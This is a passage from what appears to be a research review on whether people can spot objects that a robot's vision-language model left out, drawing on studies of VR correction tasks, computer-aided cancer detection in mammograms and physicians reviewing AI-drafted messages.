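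In the practice trial, participants took an average of 35 seconds to add the missing object on the screen and 81 seconds in virtual reality, where the controls were less familiar. They got faster with practice only in virtual reality, which most preferred. Many also moved objects that the robot had detected correctly. Wozniak and colleagues think this was partly because the virtual objects did not look exactly like the real ones, which made it hard to tell what counted as an error.

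These results show that people can repair an omission when they know there is one. Every trial had exactly one missing object out of three, so the study doesn't test whether a user would notice a missing wine glass among twenty objects. It also had no trials with wrongly included objects for comparison.

#### Evidence from medical images

A study of a different task gives more direct evidence on overlooked omissions. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) asked people with no medical training to look for cancers in mammograms. A computer drew red boxes around suspicious areas. One image in ten contained a cancer, and the box marked it in 60% of those images, marked something else in 20% and was missing in 20%.

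In an experiment with 20 participants, people missed the fewest cancers when a box marked them, more when the box was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no box. In a second experiment, participants missed fewer cancers if they searched the image and gave an answer before seeing the boxes than if they saw the boxes from the start, and they did not raise more false alarms. But when the boxes were optional, participants chose to see them for only 34% of the images.

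Warning users that a system makes mistakes helps only in some conditions. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested warnings about errors in the boxes that mark possible cancers on medical images. A mild warning made no difference. When half of the images contained cancer, a strong warning reduced both false alarms and missed cancers in images with a misplaced box. When only one image in ten did, it still reduced false alarms but not misses. A robot that usually selects well would probably make serious omissions only rarely, so a notice telling users to check carefully may not help much.

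Other evidence suggests that people don't overlook omissions more often than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors, so they missed most errors of both kinds.

Neither task closely resembles approving a robot's masks. A wine glass is much easier to see than a tumour, and people know their own kitchens. The user would instead have trouble thinking of the glass while looking at a picture that highlights a mug and a tray.

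A person may be able to check the outlines even if they are not very precise. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (2024), people counted objects with the help of a detector. Badly placed boxes slowed them down but did not make them less accurate or reduce their trust. Missed and false detections did reduce trust.

Kunar's second experiment suggests asking users what matters before showing them the robot's selection. For everyday tasks, though, this would bring back much of the work the VLM was meant to save. Another option, which also needs testing, is to highlight the *unselected* objects near the arm's planned path and ask whether the robot may touch them. The wine glass would then be highlighted because the VLM had left it out, so the user would not have to think of it unprompted.
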